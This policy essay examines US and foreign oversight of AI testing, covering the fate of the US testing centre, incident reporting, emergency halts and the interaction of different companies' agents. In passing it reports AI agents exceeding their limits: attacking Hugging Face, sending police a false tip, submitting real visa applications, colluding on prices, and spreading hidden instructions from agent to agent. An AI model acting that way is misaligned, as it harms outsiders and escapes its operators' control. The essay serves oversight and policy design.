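The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, though no law required them to. Congress had no part in creating it. The centre still lacked formal authorisation in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so each administration was free to reshape it.

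In June 2025, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". It became the AI industry's main contact in the government and concentrated on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But Transformer reports that the centre went on testing advanced models as it had under Biden, and that people in the field rate its technical staff among the best in Washington.

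By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and had voluntary agreements with five developers. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic began under Biden. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced by NIST on May 5, also allow tests after a model's release. Edwards reports that NIST had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Secretary Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI plan. The centre's terms of access to models can therefore change with the Secretary's priorities.

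In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. The announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from NIST's website in May. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release.

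In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The centre was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence".

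### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar story from the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. According to that story, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

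The two accounts differ in detail, but they agree on who is gaining control and cite different officials, former ones in one account and a serving one in the other. The basic claim is therefore probably true, though the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Neither account claims that anyone has altered a finding.

The reasons for the earlier events are less certain than the events themselves. Burns's departure and the missing web page were publicly visible, but it was unnamed people who told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the page's removal and that Cairncross was among those who told the centre to stop publishing. The Journal's article, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also reports that some officials blamed Burns's removal on the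 administration's feud with Anthropic.

There is a reasonable argument for moving the centre closer to the President. When it was further away, it was only a marginal participant in the government's main decisions about AI models in 2026, according to Transformer, and nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to it. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the move. The move might also bring the centre more money. Kratsios has told Congress that it needs more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and a request for money may be more likely to succeed if the person making it also runs the office.

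That would help a body whose job is to advise the President, but the companies in a joint test also have to believe the results. If the centre finds that Anthropic's agent started a conflict with OpenAI's, both companies have more reason to doubt the finding if it passed through a political office first. The centre could still brief the White House every day if it had sole control over what its reports said and when they came out.

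### What the centre can afford

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80–90 million.

| Budget | Amount a year | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
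| US centre, regular funding | $10 million | In force |
| US centre, with half of its loan | About $15 million | In force |
| US centre, AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Bill in the House |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | In force |
| US centre, Great American AI Act | $100 million, for fiscal 2027–2029 | Draft bill |

A budget of $10 million would not cover a full programme of joint tests. Testing 60 pairs of models thoroughly in a single scenario would take 180,000 runs and could use up to 8 trillion tokens, which would cost about $8 million at an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens. The shorter test, which starts every run at a deadlock, would need 3,540 runs and cost about $160,000. The centre could therefore afford some useful joint tests now, if it knew which situations to test.

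Developers could donate the computing power, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the laboratory would then depend on the companies it was testing, and a company that disliked a line of inquiry could donate less.

Even with more money, a government laboratory would have to help develop methods for testing agents and judging the results, as well as apply them. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task like booking a flight.

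Congress has been slow to provide the money. The AI Security and Innovation Act caps funding at $20 million because House rules prevented a larger figure. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the House Science Committee had approved eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package, but none had reached the House floor. Representative Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the package's two sponsors, has since been reworking its safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

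### The order to cut off Fable 5

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. The order was formally a Commerce Department export control, and MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that it also covered a second model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 went offline, presumably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality and so had to cut off everyone.

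The government cited national security. Gillian Hadfield, the scholar behind the idea of licensed private regulators, summarised Anthropic's reply in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Anthropic disputed that the technique flagged by officials was dangerous, said that rival models could do the same, and complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence. Hadfield took no side, but wrote that "we have no neutral way to settle it".

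A test could settle part of the dispute. Suppose a laboratory tries the technique 1,000 times on Fable 5 and 1,000 times on a rival model. If it works 300 times on Fable 5 and 290 times on the rival, there is little reason to ban one and leave the other on sale. The government has a much better case if it works only 3 times on the rival. These numbers are invented, but CAISI was well placed to find the real ones because it had agreements with five developers.

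The centre seems to have done its own testing of the model a few days before the shutdown. But officials told it that same month to stop publishing, so the public couldn't weigh its results against Anthropic's claims. Transformer found that the results had little influence inside the government either. It attributes the decision to a struggle among officials and business leaders who had influence with the President. Afterwards the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, neither of whom oversees the centre, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

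A government can restrict a product and still test it fairly if different people do the two jobs and the testers can publish a result that embarrasses the people who imposed the restriction. In June the tester was part of the department that issued the order, and it couldn't publish. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic also gave people a reason to distrust even a correct finding against the company. They would have the same doubts about a joint test in which the centre blamed Anthropic's agent.

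The order also means that a developer that volunteers an unreleased model for testing now knows the government may block it. Withholding a model might look just as risky, so developers will probably keep cooperating, but partly out of fear. Five Democratic senators wrote that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, and complained about a "black-box" process. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) is addressed to six senior officials, which suggests it was hard to tell who had made the decision.

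Hadfield's answer is to use licensed verifiers and a court. Under the Great American AI Act, as she describes it, private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A judge would see the evidence, and the company could respond to it. But CAISI, working with the White House science office and the security agencies, would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Under this procedure, a White House that wanted to hurt or help one developer could no longer just order a shutdown, but it could press for a risk threshold that had the same effect.

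### The British institute

UK AISI has no power to regulate developers, and its independence rests mostly on custom. It is part of a government department, so ministers could in principle stop it from publishing, as the White House stopped CAISI. It also has ties to politicians and the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

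But the institute has published far more freely. Its report on the July tests in which agents targeted real people is strong evidence of openness, because it embarrassed the institute.

Developers also give UK AISI good access. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. This evidence is limited, because CAISI may have found problems in classified tests that the companies can't describe, and UK AISI ought to find more because it has more than three times CAISI's staff.

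The British example shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government and still publish its work. Leung's two jobs give the institute the kind of influence that supporters of the White House move want for CAISSI, and it has continued to publish while she holds both. The example does not show that this would continue under a government that wanted a finding suppressed.

Britain also has less at stake when American developers compete, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That could make UK AISI a better host than CAISSI for some joint tests. But the United States could cut off UK AISI's access to American models. An order barring all foreign nationals from using a model would, on its face, cover British officials testing it. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July, so the June order didn't shut it out for long, if at all, but a later order might.

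### Keeping companies, politicians and secrecy in check

Companies could capture a public tester because it depends on them for models, staff and computing power. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI was never independent of industry, because it relied on voluntary agreements and presented itself as companies' contact in the government. She reports that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire almost 70% of new AI PhDs. Burns came from Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions.

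Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and funding from both governments and philanthropists. The network would reduce companies' financial power over testers. But even a well-funded institute can't test a model that the developer won't show it, so it would also need a legal right to see the model.

In 2026, though, the reported interference with CAISI came from the White House, while OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. No company is reported to have got one of CAISI's findings changed.

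Companies might also make a public tester look unnecessary. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, leading developers signed an accord with Trump in September, promising to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and convene an independent committee by January 31, 2027. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing. One possible role is testing different developers' agents together, because an auditor working for one developer has no right to test a rival's agent.

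The usual way to protect an agency from political direction is to set out its functions in law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do for CAISI's current functions. This would make it harder for a President to abolish the centre or quietly hand its work to another office. But it would not by itself have saved Burns's job. A director would also need a fixed term and legal limits on the grounds for dismissal. None of the bills discussed here is reported to include either, and American presidents dispute how far Congress can restrict their power to dismiss officials.

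Placing the tester outside the Commerce Department would address another conflict of interest. The department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. It also controls exports of AI chips and, as in June, access to models. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quotes unnamed former officials who accuse the department of ignoring evidence of smuggling to China. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Neither the accusation nor the investigation is a finding of wrongdoing, but a tester inside the department will share its reputation.

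Lawmakers disagree about where the centre should go. The Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, while the AI Security and Innovation Act only calls for a study of whether to move it. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered the departments of Energy, State or War. Energy has powerful computers and experience with national security work, but its secretary answers to the President just as Lutnick does. In the 1970s Congress took the board that investigates plane crashes out of the Transportation Department so that investigators could criticise the department's own rules. That is a better model for a coordinator than moving it from one cabinet department to another.

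Security agencies would probably also make the centre more secretive. In November the National Cyber Director's office refused to release key documents about the government's voluntary framework for testing AI models, and in September it had agreed to a deal with a nonprofit that had sued for information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, warned in the Associated Press's report that treating safety as a security matter overshadows privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Intelligence officials would give low priority to consumer harms such as two booking agents overcharging tourists.

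Hatheway wants testers to publish their methods and results. A law could require this by a deadline, such as 60 days after a model's release. Some details have to stay secret, including instructions for an attack that still works. The senators who complained about the Fable 5 order suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex where necessary, and that format would also suit test reports. The public part could name the models, describe the scenarios and give the failure rates. Someone other than the White House would have to decide what belonged in the annex, or an official could hide an awkward result there.

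A duty to publish would help joint tests more than any of the other remedies. It would make pressure from companies or politicians easier to detect, because outsiders could repeat a test on the released models and compare results. It would also cost little, and it wouldn't depend on a President's willingness to keep a director he dislikes.

### American and Chinese developers

A coordinator inside the US government could in principle treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike, but it could hardly claim to be neutral between them and a Chinese rival. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page describes the country as in a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." Trump gave his new Super Intelligence Force the same aim.

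CAISI's supporters in Congress often value it for its help in that race. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote that its research strengthens "America's AI competitive ecosystem", and he cited a CAISI evaluation that found shortcomings and risks in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Khanna, a Democrat, wants the centre to publish more about Chinese propaganda. The centre has support in both parties as a result, but a Chinese developer has good reason to distrust its findings.

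The centre could still be neutral in a more modest sense, by putting American and Chinese models through the same tests, judging them by the same thresholds and publishing both sets of results. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a laboratory in Paris or Beijing can repeat an American test of them, but nobody outside the agreements can repeat a test of an unreleased American model. To make the comparison fair, the centre would have to use released models from both countries and test them all with their safeguards on or all with them off.

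Joint tests raise a harder problem, because laboratories may disagree about which agent is at fault. Suppose a traveller's agent runs on an American model and a hotel's agent on a Chinese one, and the two sometimes agree on absurd prices. An American laboratory might blame the hotel's agent for 80 of 100 failures, while a Chinese laboratory blames it for 30. If both examined the same 100 transcripts under rules they had written down beforehand, they could go through the cases where they disagreed. Neither laboratory would need to be neutral, because each could catch the other's bias.

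That would require cooperation American lawmakers may not want. The Great American AI Act would have the government form coalitions on AI standards with like-minded countries, and a summary of the draft expressly excludes China. A third country might be an easier host. Singapore, for example, has already led part of an international testing exercise.

American and Chinese agents may interact more often whatever Washington decides. The senators warned that sudden restrictions on American models encourage customers abroad to switch to Chinese ones. If they are right, an order like the one against Fable 5 would increase the number of Chinese agents in use, which are the agents an American coordinator has the least authority to test.

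## What powers would a coordinator need?

A laboratory would need a law or a contract to give it the right to read a company's records or switch off its agents, even if American and Chinese developers both trusted it. The power a coordinator needs depends on the failure. Two companies will probably welcome help when their booking agents keep misunderstanding each other, but they may not when their agents keep prices high. The table lists five powers, from weakest to strongest.

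| Power | Failures it suits | Main cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access to agents for testing | Miscoordination, which both companies want to fix | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Protected voluntary reporting | Near-misses and small failures that recur | Staff time and the risk that a report ends up in court |
| Compulsory reporting | Break-ins and other failures that a company would rather hide | Record-keeping, lawsuits and damage to reputation |
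| Compulsory testing | Collusion and conflict that mainly hurt outsiders | The price of the tests and delayed releases |
| Authority to halt agents | Runaway loops and fast-spreading attacks | Interrupted business, including after false alarms |

### From asking to ordering

Voluntary access is roughly what CAISSI has now, but the developer with the least careful agents has the most reason to refuse it.

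Reporting is less intrusive for a company, because outsiders don't need access to its models. But when agents from two companies are involved in a failure, a coordinator often needs reports from both companies to understand it. Suppose each company voluntarily reports 30% of these failures. If they decide independently, the coordinator receives both reports for only 9% of failures (0.3 × 0.3), although it receives at least one for 51% (1 − 0.7²). If a law raises each company's reporting rate to 90%, the coordinator receives both reports for 81%.

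A narrower power to demand the other company's records whenever one company reports a failure would achieve much of the same. Voluntary reports would then be enough to give the coordinator both companies' records for 51% of the failures between them. The reporting company would have to know whose agent its own had met, so this power depends on agent identifiers or some other clue. The percentages are invented, and companies probably tend to report the same serious failures, which would make 9% too low an estimate of how many failures both report. Still, voluntary reporting works worse for failures between companies than for failures inside one.

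Compulsory testing could expose collusion that neither developer wants to find. A law might require a developer to enter its agent in a joint test before release, or within a few months afterward. Testing before release protects the public sooner, but it could leave one developer waiting for a rival's model.

The power to halt agents is the hardest to use well. Suppose a halt costs companies $2 million in lost business and prevents a $100 million failure if the danger is real. The halt is worth it whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%. A coordinator that followed this rule could be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still be acting sensibly, though the companies it interrupted would probably disagree. A very short pause that costs $10,000 and works just as well is easier to justify, because it is worth it whenever the chance of danger is above 0.01%.

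### How pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known system of protected reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, traces the reporting system to the investigation of a 1974 crash that revealed this failure to share information.

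The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American pilots and can suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to it. NASA, the space agency, therefore runs the reporting system, though the FAA pays for it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to send NASA reports of actual or potential safety problems. According to NASA, the people who work on the reports include active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics.

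People who file reports get two kinds of protection, one of which is confidentiality. NASA removes the names of people and companies, and the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to discipline anybody (NASA, 2021). Confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the responsible agency with the name attached.

The other protection is limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and the FAA learns of it from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if four conditions hold. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not call the pilot's competence into question. The pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA a report within 10 days.

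A report like United's can now reach someone who can warn every airline. The FAA uses the reports to find defects in the national aviation system and to support research on human error. But NASA can't order an airline or airport to fix anything. It is hard to say how many crashes the reports have prevented. The reports also don't measure how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary.

### What would carry over to AI

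Near-misses between AI agents could be just as informative. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of them can reveal which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. But AI developers mostly lack the incentive that pilots have to report near-misses, which is protection from penalties that could affect their licences. American AI developers don't need a licence, so a regulator has much less to waive.

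Companies have more to fear from lawsuits, since, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may reveal when a company found out about a failure and what its engineers knew. A law could keep the report itself out of court, but it should leave the underlying records available to victims. Otherwise, a company could keep evidence out of court just by reporting it.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands. With six leading developers, a random guess would be right one time in six, and the details of an unusual failure would usually narrow it down further. A coordinator would also need to keep the companies' names for a while, since it can't match two companies' reports without knowing whose agents interacted.

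The coordinator would also need to decide when the deadline starts. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October, according to Hoefer. A 10-day limit that ran from the event would have expired long before Anthropic detected the tip. The AOPA describes a better rule, under which the 10 days can start when the person became aware of the violation or should have become aware of it. Without the "should have" condition, a company could extend its deadline by not monitoring its agents.

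### The crash of May 6, 2010

Reports arrive too late to stop a failure that lasts minutes. The stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010, is the best-documented failure of this kind among automated systems with different owners. The account below follows the findings of September 30, 2010, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

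By 2:30 p.m. that day, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies had already fallen about 2.5%. At 2:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

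High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, bought many of these contracts and then began to sell them, often to each other. This raised the volume of trading, so the investor's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, so they added almost no real demand.

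The loop resembles the booksellers'. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within a minute and nobody else is trading. For every contract it sold in one minute, the program then sells 0.09*n* in the next, so its sales grow if *n* is above about 11 and otherwise shrink. The investor chose the 9% and other traders determined *n*, so no one party controlled whether sales would grow.

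At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-mini contracts trade, automatically stopped trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices also quickly returned to normal, according to the FIA, the futures industry's trade association, although the number of offers did not recover as fast. The pause may well have helped by giving buyers time to return, but this is only one case, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause.

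The pause also applied to only one market. Buyers were disappearing from the stock market as well, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, while other exchanges kept trading them. The existing market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because after 2:30 p.m. it required a 20% fall in the Dow, which fell by less than 10%. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled the most extreme trades.

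### Five weeks for a pause, ten years for a record

Regulators changed the rules at very different speeds.

| Measure | Start | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute pause when a large company's share price moves 10% within five minutes | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Price bands that block trades too far from recent prices | April 2013 | Almost 3 years |
| Market-wide halts after falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, instead of 10%, 20% and 30% | April 2013 | Almost 3 years |
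| Brokers begin to send records to the consolidated audit trail | June 2020 | 10 years |

The audit trail took longest, even though investigators had needed it from the start. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC (2010) said that the systems for collecting trading data were neither standardised nor fully automated, and that reconstructing even a few hours of trading was an enormous undertaking. They took nearly five months to publish their main findings. In July 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to design a shared database. It approved their plan in November 2016, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020. The database's cost is still an issue, and in March the trading firm Virtu (2026) told its clients that the SEC had approved another change to save money.

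An automatic pause needs only one number and one rule, while a shared record requires hundreds of firms to describe their actions in the same format. A coordinator for AI agents would therefore probably have simple automatic limits years before it had complete records. It would be wise to settle the record format early, while there are fewer companies to persuade.

### Agents without an exchange

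The Chicago exchange could stop trading because every E-mini order passed through its computers. An online marketplace similarly controls every listing on its site. The booksellers' spiral raised both prices by nearly 27% a day, so Amazon could have stopped it on the first day by suspending any listing whose price rose by more than 10% in a day.

The open internet has no single place where agents can be stopped. The closest equivalent is the set of servers on which developers run their models. An agent that uses a commercial model has to contact those servers every time it plans its next step, so a handful of developers could stop a large share of the world's agents within minutes. But if 7 million agents were running on a model and 700 of them were attacking someone, a general pause would stop about 10,000 harmless agents for every harmful one. Agent identifiers would let a developer stop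 only the suspected attackers. Neither method would affect an agent that runs on its owner's computer using a model anyone can download.

It is also unclear what should trigger a pause. Stock exchanges can use price, which is public and usually moves slowly, but there is no equivalent number for a hidden instruction spreading from agent to agent. A surge in messages, payments or failed logins might work as a trigger, but the first day of a big sale could cause the same surge.

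To halt agents, speed matters more than the authority to give an order. The flash crash was mostly over before any official could have arranged a call, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in on a Saturday morning. Halts would therefore need to come mainly from automatic triggers that developers and marketplaces install in advance. The coordinator could set minimum standards for the triggers, test them, and decide afterwards whether a halt had been justified. It would need direct authority mainly to keep agents switched off when a company wanted to restart them too soon.

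### The White House accord

None of this exists in American law, though the government has begun to deal with reporting. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

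The accord's signatories promised four layers of control: monitoring of their own models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. They also promised to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House met the companies on December 3 and announced deadlines, including one of January 31, 2027 for minimum standards for their internal controls.

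If the companies keep these promises, fewer agents should attack outsiders. But each auditor will examine only one company's controls, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The accord treats each company as responsible for its own technology. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to arrange joint tests, subject to competition law, but the accord doesn't require them to.

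### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the President and his chief of staff. According to the Hindustan Times, its charter covers whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

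Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, MeriTalk (2026) reports. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build the reporting system. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the Force's first formal meeting on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

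The Force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, but accounts differ on when the period began. Counting from Trump's announcement, the deadline is February 1, 2027. Stan counts from October 15, when the Force adopted its charter, which makes the deadline February 12. As far as is publicly known, the Force had not published its recommendations or introduced a reporting rule by December 3. Representative Lori Trahan has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

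The planned system also differs from the aviation model because NASA can't punish a pilot who reports a mistake, whereas one of the Force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. The Justice Department's own task force organises its criminal and civil enforcement on AI and serves as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company's lawyers would probably advise it to tell such a system no more than it had to.

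The government could require a brief notice of each serious incident and send it to the Force, while a separate body collected fuller reports in confidence. NIST, which houses CAISSI, is a plausible choice for that body because it has no power to punish developers. However, it is part of the Commerce Department, which in June ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so the law would need to limit what NIST could share with the rest of the department.

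### What counts as an incident

The most detailed American document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on October 16, 2026, by NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, which helps defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

Several of the three agencies' recommendations would have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. The agencies advise companies to limit communication between agents to intended channels, build ways to stop agents quickly, and give outsiders a way to report harm. They also advise companies to notify affected parties and the government. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both done so promptly, they might not have taken a week to connect what each knew.

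The definitions fit failures between different companies' agents much less well. A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The July attack clearly qualifies, and a purchasing agent's spending more than its limit probably would too.

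Two hotel-pricing agents that learned to keep prices high would usually not qualify as a control incident, because neither would have broken its own operator's rules. The same is true of the shopping agents that all switch to one energy supplier at once. A reporting system built on this definition would therefore collect no reports of either case. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and it spreads from agent to agent, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, so they don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. That case may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which other rules cover.

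A better definition would also cover harm from the combined behaviour of agents with different operators, even if every agent stayed within its limits. It would also have to settle who reports such harm. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification. When an insurer's agent and a garage's agent produce an absurd bill, the insurer and the garage, as deployers, are likely to notice first, but the developers may be the only ones who can explain it.

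### The European Commission's powers

Europe has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the European market, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

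Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act therefore contains versions of compulsory reporting, compulsory testing and a power to take a model off the market, though only for one developer's model at a time. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition could cover harm from two companies' agents even if both agents followed their instructions, but it leaves out near-misses and most price collusion.

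The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies to consider when assessing a model's risks. This gives European supervisors a more direct way to address interaction failures than anything in the American accord or practices. But a developer can meet the requirement without testing its model with a rival's, by using copies of its own model or scripted partners instead.

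If the Commission had grounds to evaluate two developers' models, it might be able to gain access to both and run them in the same environment. The Act doesn't explicitly provide for a joint test, and a developer might object that the Commission was investigating its rival's model at its expense. The Commission has not announced such a test.

The Commission's powers are weaker against a failure in progress. Withdrawing a model involves a formal decision, which takes far longer than the few hours the agents needed to get into Hugging Face. A withdrawal also applies only to models on the European market, and most of those agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to developers, so they wouldn't let it order the insurer or the garage to switch off its agent.
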